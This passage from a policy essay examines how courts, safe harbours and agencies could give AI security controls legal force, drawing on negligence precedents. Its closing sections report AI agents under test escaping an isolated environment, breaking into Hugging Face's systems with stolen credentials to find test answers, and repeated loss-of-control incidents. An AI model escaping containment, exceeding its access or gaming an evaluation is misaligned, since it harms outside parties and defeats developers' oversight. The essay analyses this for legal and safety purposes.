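Standards bodies reply that sales pay for the drafting, and that without the income they would have to charge participants more. This would be a serious problem for Braun's proposal, since freelance hackers already find it hard to take part. But charging for the finished standard also excludes hackers, and fewer people will look for gaps in the controls if every copy costs €100. NIST avoids the problem because federal agencies hold no US copyright in their own work. A private body could give the standard away and recover its costs from companies seeking certification.

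Someone must also defend a binding standard in court. In 1936 the Supreme Court struck down a law that let a majority of coal producers and miners set binding wages and hours for the rest. Four years later it upheld a scheme in which private coal boards proposed prices and a public commission made the final decision. The electricity system follows the second pattern, and a company that objects to a NERC standard can challenge FERC's approval in a federal appeals court. An AI security standard that became binding as soon as Braun's four groups agreed on it would be much easier to overturn than one that an agency had examined and approved.

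Judicial review slows standard-setting. After *James Elliott*, the Commission examined draft standards much more strictly, and companies complained of a growing backlog. An agency that expects a lawsuit will also want a written reason for every control. Providing these reasons is a considerable burden for a list that changes several times a year, but a small one for controls on networks and buildings, so it makes sense to give those controls legal force first.

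## Making a standard binding through the courts

No American agency has the power to turn a list of AI security controls into law. Braun's plan relies on the courts instead. "Let's let case law go to work," he said on Forcepoint's podcast. American courts have used private standards to judge negligence for about a century, but in cybersecurity cases they have rarely reached the question of what care a company owes.

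### How a voluntary standard enters a negligence case

Suppose an AI company's agent breaks into a hospital's computers during a test, and the hospital sues for negligence. It has to prove four things:

1. Duty. The company owed the hospital reasonable care, which depends largely on whether it could have foreseen harm to such a victim.
2. Breach. The company took less care than a reasonable company would have taken in its position. Lawyers call that level of care the standard of care.
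3. Causation. Reasonable care would have prevented the break-in.
4. Damage. The hospital suffered a kind of loss that the law compensates.

A published list of controls matters most in deciding whether the company breached its duty of care. If the list requires an allowlist for every agent and the company had none, the hospital's expert can show the jury that requirement and explain the reason for it. The company can reply that the control did not suit its tests or that it had an equally good alternative. Most American courts treat compliance with a voluntary standard as evidence of reasonable care and departure from it as evidence of negligence, but neither is conclusive. If a statute requires the same control, many states treat an unexcused violation as a breach in itself.

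The list of controls can also help establish a duty of care, because a company can hardly call an attack unforeseeable if its own engineers helped write a control against it.

### The T.J. Hooper

In March 1928 two tugs, the *T.J. Hooper* and the *Montrose*, were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York when a gale sank two of the barges off New Jersey. Other tugs had heard storm warnings on the radio and taken shelter, but these two had no working receivers. Their owner could fairly say that only one tug line supplied radios as a rule.

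In 1932, Judge Learned Hand rejected the excuse that tugs did not usually carry radios. He wrote that a suitable radio cost little and that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting useful devices. Industry custom is evidence of reasonable care, but the courts decide what care is required. The case was strictly about whether the tugs were seaworthy, but courts have applied Hand's reasoning to negligence in general.

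An AI company therefore cannot escape liability just by showing that its competitors were equally careless. Under the same rule, a company that followed every control on Braun's list could still be held liable if a court found the list too lax.

### The Hand formula

In a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour while its attendant was ashore, Hand expressed the test as a formula. Leaving out a precaution is negligent if *B* < *P* × *L*, where *B* is the cost of the precaution, *P* the probability of the accident and *L* the loss it would cause. Few precautions remove a risk completely, so in practice the test compares a precaution's cost with the reduction in expected loss.

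Suppose a control costs $5 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of a $400 million loss from 3% to 1%. The expected yearly loss falls from $12 million to $4 million. That $8 million reduction is more than the control costs, so leaving it out looks negligent. But if the company's expert persuades the jury that the control would only have cut the chance to 2%, the reduction is $4 million, which is less than the control costs, and leaving it out looks reasonable.

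Nobody has measured these probabilities for AI companies, so each side could find an expert to support its figure. An agreed list would help because the drafters would have decided, before any lawsuit, that the control was worth its cost. Juries also rarely see the formula. Judges usually ask them what a reasonably careful company would have done, and a list gives them a more concrete answer than a dispute about percentages.

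The formula also counts harm to other people. A court should therefore find it negligent to omit the $50 million safeguard in the earlier example, which saved the company $30 million a year and other people $60 million. But the threat of a lawsuit makes the safeguard worth buying only if the company expects to pay for more than a third of the harm to others, since it needs another $20 million in savings to cover the safeguard's cost. Judging by past lawsuits over data breaches, a company is unlikely to expect to pay that much.

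### Why breach victims rarely get a judgment

Victims who sue in federal court need standing, meaning a concrete injury that the court can remedy. In *Reilly v. Ceridian* (2011), an appeals court dismissed a suit over a hack that exposed about 27,000 people's payroll records, because nobody had yet misused them. In 2015, another appeals court let customers sue the retailer Neiman Marcus after fraudulent charges appeared on 9,200 of the 350,000 cards exposed. The Supreme Court ruled in *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021) that a risk of future harm is not enough by itself for damages. People endangered by a theft of model weights would therefore probably have no claim in federal court until somebody used the stolen model to harm them.

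The economic loss rule usually prevents people from recovering financial losses in negligence if they suffered no injury or property damage. Under this rule, a bank lost its claim against the retailer BJ's Wholesale Club for the cost of replacing stolen cards (*Sovereign Bank v. BJ's*, 2008). That court was applying Pennsylvania law, but in 2018 Pennsylvania's own supreme court let 62,000 hospital employees sue their employer over stolen data (*Dittman v. UPMC*). California's supreme court was stricter in 2019, when it refused to compensate businesses that had lost customers because of a huge gas leak nearby. If an AI agent disabled a payment network, Californian shops that lost a day's sales might get nothing.

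Causation is hard to prove because stolen data leaves few traces. In *Resnick v. AvMed* (2012), thieves took unencrypted laptops from a health insurer, and two customers had their identities stolen 10 and 14 months later. The appeals court let their case continue because the laptops held the kind of information the fraudsters had used. People harmed with a stolen AI model would find causation harder to prove, since a criminal who used the model to write malicious software might leave no evidence of which model it was.

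AvMed then settled for $3 million, so its customers never had to prove the connection at trial. Equifax, a credit-reporting company, also settled. In 2017 it failed to install an available fix for a known flaw, and thieves took data on 147 million people. A judge allowed negligence claims to proceed in January 2019, and that July Equifax agreed to pay up to $700 million, less than $5 for each person affected. No court ever ruled on how quickly a company must install a critical fix.

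Contracts can also block a claim. After a breach of guests' records at Marriott, an appeals court in 2025 enforced a term in which loyalty programme members had waived the right to bring class actions. Few people will sue on their own over a stolen passport number. Contracts between businesses usually cap damages, though the cap may not cover extreme carelessness. After a faulty CrowdStrike update grounded thousands of Delta flights in 2024, a Georgia judge let Delta sue for gross negligence despite a limit in its contract.

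These obstacles matter less when an AI agent breaks into another company, because the victim has logs, lawyers and definite repair costs, and may never have signed a contract with the developer. The obstacles matter much more when model weights are stolen, because the developer may be the only party that can show an immediate loss.

### Have decades of lawsuits produced clear rules?

Courts have mostly not made security standards binding. A typical ruling in a breach case decides whether the suit may continue, assuming the plaintiff's allegations are true. It gives other companies little idea of which safeguards they need.

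Disputes over fraudulent bank transfers are an encouraging exception. Under American commercial law, a bank generally bears the loss when thieves steal from a business customer's account, unless it followed a "commercially reasonable" security procedure. In *Patco v. People's United Bank* (2012), thieves withdrew about $589,000 from a Maine building company's account. The bank had set its software to ask security questions on every transfer above $1, which gave malicious software many more chances to record the answers. The appeals court compared the bank's security system with regulators' written guidance and other banks' practice, and found the system unreasonable.

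Two years later, *Choice Escrow v. BancorpSouth* involved a Missouri company that had lost $440,000 after declining an option that required two employees to approve each transfer. That court also consulted the guidance, and it ruled for the bank. The two cases show that banks should offer strong controls and that customers take a risk by refusing them.

In these cases, a statute defined the question the courts had to decide, written guidance helped them decide it, and the losses were exact sums. A list of AI controls would supply only the written guidance. The cases suggest that courts can use such a list well, but only if the other obstacles are removed.

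### When government agencies sue

Agencies can avoid some of these obstacles because they can sue without having been harmed themselves. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can sue over "unfair" business practices that cause substantial injury, if consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury and the benefits do not outweigh it. This test is close to the Hand formula.

Hackers broke into the Wyndham hotel group's systems three times in 2008 and 2009, exposing more than 619,000 customers' card details and causing at least $10.6 million in fraud. When the FTC sued, Wyndham argued that the agency had no authority over cybersecurity and had never explained what it required. An appeals court ruled against Wyndham in 2015 because the test in the FTC Act was enough warning, especially for a company that had already been hacked twice. In the settlement, Wyndham agreed to yearly audits based on PCI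 DSS, the card industry's standard, which made a private standard legally enforceable against the company.

The FTC did worse against LabMD, a small cancer-testing laboratory where an employee's file-sharing program had exposed data on 9,300 patients. The FTC ordered LabMD to set up a "reasonably designed" security programme. In 2018 an appeals court struck down the order because it named no specific act for LabMD to do or stop doing, so no judge could tell whether LabMD had obeyed. The FTC has since put more detail into its orders. With an agreed list of auditable controls, the FTC could have solved the problem by copying the relevant entries into the LabMD order.

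California tried to define reasonable security in advance. In a 2016 report on data breaches, Attorney General Kamala Harris wrote that an organisation lacked reasonable security if it failed to implement all the CIS Controls that applied to it. The statement did not bind any court, but it warned companies how the attorney general would interpret the law. Since 2020, Californians have also been able to claim fixed damages, originally $100 to $750 each, if thieves take certain personal data because a business lacked reasonable security. At those rates, a breach affecting 100,000 people could cost a business at least $10 million even if nobody could prove a loss. An attorney general could quickly endorse a list of AI controls, but fixed damages would need a new law.

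The False Claims Act gives the federal government a stronger tool against its own contractors. The defence contractor MORSECORP told the Pentagon that it scored 104 out of a possible 110 on the NIST requirements for sensitive information. In July 2022 its consultant calculated a score of −142, and MORSECORP took almost a year to correct its report. In 2025 it paid $4.6 million to settle, of which the whistleblower received $851,000.

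Because the standard was an auditable list, the government had to prove only that MORSECORP had knowingly misreported its compliance, not that its security was unreasonable or that anyone had broken in. The reward also gives employees a reason to report failures that an annual audit could miss. But an AI developer that sells nothing to the government has little to fear from the Act.

### Laws that reward compliance

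A compliance safe harbour gives a company a defence in court if it followed a recognised standard. Ohio passed the first general one for cybersecurity in 2018. A business there can defeat a negligence claim over a data breach by showing that it had a written security programme that "reasonably conforms" to one of several standards, including the NIST framework, SP 800-53 and the CIS Controls. If the standard changes, the business has a year to conform to the new version. Other states have adopted variations of the law.

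| State and year | Who can use it | What the company gains |
|---|---|---|
| Ohio, 2018 | Businesses that follow a listed text | A complete defence to negligence claims |
| Utah, 2021 | Similar, unless they knew of the threat and did not act in time | A complete defence |
| Connecticut, 2021 | Similar | Protection from punitive damages |
| Iowa, 2023 | Similar | A complete defence |
| Texas, 2025 | Businesses with fewer than 250 employees, with lighter duties for the smallest | Protection from punitive damages |

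As they stand, these laws would do little for AI developers because they deal with breaches of personal data. They do not clearly cover stolen model weights or an agent that breaks into someone else's computers.

California's SB 813, which Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, would have created a safe harbour for AI. The attorney general would have licensed private "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" to certify AI developers. As first drafted, the bill gave certified developers a defence against lawsuits over injuries or property damage caused by their models. The bill stalled in the Senate appropriations committee that May. Fathom, the non-profit group behind the idea, has since promoted it in other states under the name "independent verification organisations". A federal bill, the RISE Act, would instead protect developers when professionals such as doctors use their models,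 provided the developers publish certain technical documents about those models.

The best argument for a safe harbour is that it gives companies a reason to adopt a voluntary standard before anything goes wrong. They get some legal certainty in return for the money they spend on meeting the standard, and the state does not need a large inspectorate. Smaller developers, which cannot afford a long lawsuit, would benefit most. A safe harbour could also help when the standard is being drafted, because companies may resist ambitious controls whose only legal effect is to help plaintiffs sue them.

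The main argument against a complete defence is that it takes away the power Hand used in *The T.J. Hooper* to find a whole industry's practice negligent. If every tug company had helped to write a standard without radios, a safe harbour would have protected them all, and the barge owners would have borne the loss. Certifiers that compete for clients might also be lenient, as the card industry's scanning companies were. A company that does only what the list requires would have no legal reason to respond to a new kind of attack.

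It is also unclear how well the existing laws work. Rulings that apply Ohio's defence are very hard to find, and nobody seems to have measured whether Ohio businesses became more secure. The wording is also vague enough that two experts could easily disagree about whether a company "reasonably conforms" to the NIST framework, so the defence might not spare the company a full trial. A short, auditable list of requirements would make the defence much cheaper to prove.

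A rebuttable presumption seems better for AI than a complete defence. A court would presume that a company had taken reasonable care if an independent auditor had recently tested the controls meant to stop the attack in question. The victim could still win by showing that the company had ignored a warning, as Utah's law allows, or that the list of controls was plainly out of date.

### The Hugging Face break-in

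The best test of these ideas so far began in July 2026. OpenAI was checking the hacking skills of its GPT-5.6 Sol model and a more capable unreleased model in an environment that was supposed to be isolated, according to City & State PA (2026). The models got onto the internet and into Hugging Face's production database. They used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability, as Boone (2026) reported in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*.

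About 700 agents took part in the attack over roughly two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Hugging Face concluded that the agents were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test. It said they had accessed five customer datasets, but no other models, datasets or applications that customers use. The known damage was fairly small for such a large attack.

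Several groups went to court before the state did. On 29 September, the non-profit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI, arguing that the company is responsible for what its agents do (Lotz (2026), *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). LASST relies on California's computer crime law, which forbids knowingly accessing a computer without permission. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), LASST also cites a California law, in force since January, that bars developers from arguing in their defense that their AI caused the harm autonomously. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

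The law on autonomous harm rules out an obvious excuse, but LASST must still prove the rest of its case. It could be difficult to show that OpenAI acted "knowingly", since OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. LASST therefore stresses, as Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* reports, that OpenAI knew its agents were running without proper safeguards. But OpenAI could have known that its agents were poorly contained without knowing that they were breaking into a particular company.

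On 12 November four other non-profit groups sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI companies. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) lists further incidents, including access to an Australian government health database and a false report to the Philadelphia police. The groups want the court to halt further development, according to LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). Private plaintiffs under the Unfair Competition Law must have lost money or property, so standing is likely to be an early dispute. California's supreme court ruled in 2023 that an organisation can meet this requirement if it diverted resources to respond to the practice it is challenging.

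### What California claims

On 16 November Attorney General Rob Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group in a San Francisco state court. The state's first claim is under the Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The second is for public nuisance, a substantial and unreasonable interference with rights that the whole community shares. Bonta did not plead negligence, which makes sense because he can bring these two claims without having suffered a loss and so avoid most of the obstacles that stopped earlier plaintiffs.

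Nuisance is the less predictable claim. Californian courts have extended it before, as when they made paint companies pay to deal with lead paint in old houses. But they weigh the seriousness of the interference against the usefulness of the defendant's activity, and OpenAI will certainly point to the benefits of its research. The state also has to show a danger to the public at large. The attack mainly affected one company, so the state cites similar incidents and argues that almost any computer connected to the internet could be the next target.

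The California Attorney General's Office calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" in the introduction to its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. It alleges that OpenAI deliberately removed safeguards from models during experiments, tested them in an exploitable environment, and ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had already escaped. It also says OpenAI told state investigators it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua.

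The state evidently expects an AI developer to have at least four safeguards: a test environment that the models cannot break out of, constant monitoring, someone who acts on warning signs, and honesty with the public and investigators. It takes these largely from OpenAI's own policies and public assurances. This is a clever way to manage without an agreed standard, because OpenAI would find it hard to argue that its own promises are unreasonable.

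But a developer that had promised nothing would be better placed against a deception claim, even if its test environment were worse. The state could still call that developer's practices unfair, but it would have to prove from scratch what reasonable containment looks like.

The penalties make the promises even more important. Each defendant faces up to $2,500 per violation. If the court counted each of 80 escapes as one violation by each defendant, the penalties would total at most $400,000. Penalties for misleading statements can add up much faster. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for deceptive marketing of pelvic implants, at $1,250 per violation. The state also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the alleged violations and change its practices under a court order, which could cost far more than the penalties.

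OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the state was singling the company out over a challenge every major AI lab has identified. He also pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI has published and the safeguards it has strengthened since July, Boone reports.

The first reply resembles the tug owner's in *The T.J. Hooper*. Some evidence suggests that the industry's usual practice was weak. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that METR told Congress many leading companies rely mainly on other AI systems to watch the models they test, or on prompts telling the models how to behave. Under *The T.J. Hooper*, a court could accept that this practice was usual and still find the whole industry too lax. No court has yet tried any of the state's allegations.

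### How an agreed list would have changed the case

Suppose Braun's four groups had published a list in 2025 that required a tested allowlist for every agent, a person to review each escape alert within an hour, and a halt to testing after any confirmed escape. The state's case would depend much more on facts an auditor could check. The state could ask for the allowlist, the alert log and records of when tests stopped. If these were missing, OpenAI would have to explain why it had left out controls that its industry had helped to write.

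The state could do some of this already. NIST's SP 800-53 catalogue has long included an enhancement that has a network block all connections except approved ones. But NIST did not write it with AI agents in mind, and OpenAI could argue that nobody had agreed it applied to experiments. The federal practices on agents are more specific, but they came out in October, so they are weak evidence of what a reasonable company would have done in July.

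The state cannot easily use OpenAI's later improvements either. OpenAI says it has since built more isolated test environments, tightened internet access and added monitoring. Under California's rules of evidence, a plaintiff normally cannot use repairs made after an accident to prove that the defendant was at fault, because companies might otherwise be afraid to make them. This rule would not exclude a list published before the break-in.

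A list could also have helped OpenAI. If it had put every control in place and the agents had still escaped through an unknown flaw, it could have argued that it did what independent experts considered reasonable. It could also have argued more strongly that the whole industry faces the same challenge, by comparing itself with a common minimum. Following the list would not have been a complete defence, since the state also alleges that OpenAI ignored warnings and misled the public. Even Utah's safe harbour excludes companies that knew of a threat and failed to act in time. SB 813's defence would not have applied, because California is not suing for injury or property damage.

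The list might make the biggest difference at the end of the case. If California wins, the judge has to order OpenAI to do something specific, and as LabMD showed, an order to be reasonably secure may not survive an appeal. The non-profit groups' request to halt development is clear, but few judges would want to grant it. With the list, a judge could order OpenAI to meet particular controls and pay an independent auditor to check them every year, as Wyndham agreed to do.

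### Can Braun rely on case law?

California's suit partly supports Braun's fifth premise, that someone with power will penalise failure. The state sued within four months of the break-in, without waiting for a new AI law or an agreed standard. A coalition of 15 states had also demanded answers from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office (*Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). People have begun to sue over what chatbots say to users. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a case over a teenager's suicide, a Florida judge let several claims proceed in 2025, including negligence, according to the National Law Review. The parties later agreed to settle.

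Unlike auditors and drafting groups, courts can also compel a company to hand over internal documents and make its staff testify under oath. Bonta accuses OpenAI of answering his subpoenas mostly with public information and redacted copies. If the case continues, a judge can rule on what else OpenAI must produce. A settlement could still keep much of that material secret.

The slowness of courts is a serious weakness. Hand ruled four years after the barges sank. The Wyndham ruling came seven years after the first break-in, and the LabMD ruling came ten years after the company learned that its file was exposed. OpenAI had only just released ChatGPT four years before this December. A ruling in 2030 about how to contain the agents of 2026 may be useful for networks and access controls, but it will probably give little guidance on the agents that companies are testing by then.

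Lawsuits also depend on somebody noticing the harm. Hugging Face detected its intruders, but a company might never find out that a foreign intelligence agency had copied its weights, and if it did, it would have little reason to tell potential plaintiffs. So litigation protects least against the attackers that most worry RAND.

A company's assets also limit what it can pay in damages. Even OpenAI could not compensate the victims of a $2 trillion catastrophe, and a far smaller one would bankrupt a start-up. Because a company cannot lose more than it owns, it will spend too little on preventing the worst outcomes, even if the courts work well.

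The premise therefore holds for visible break-ins with a willing plaintiff, but not for secret theft or very large disasters. Case law alone would probably give Braun a series of settlements and a few late rulings. It would work much better alongside a short statute. The statute would make failure to meet the list presumptive evidence of negligence, presume that audited companies were not negligent, and set fixed damages for outsiders whose computers an agent breaks into. Dealing with secret theft would still require a duty to report it and a regulator with the power to inspect.
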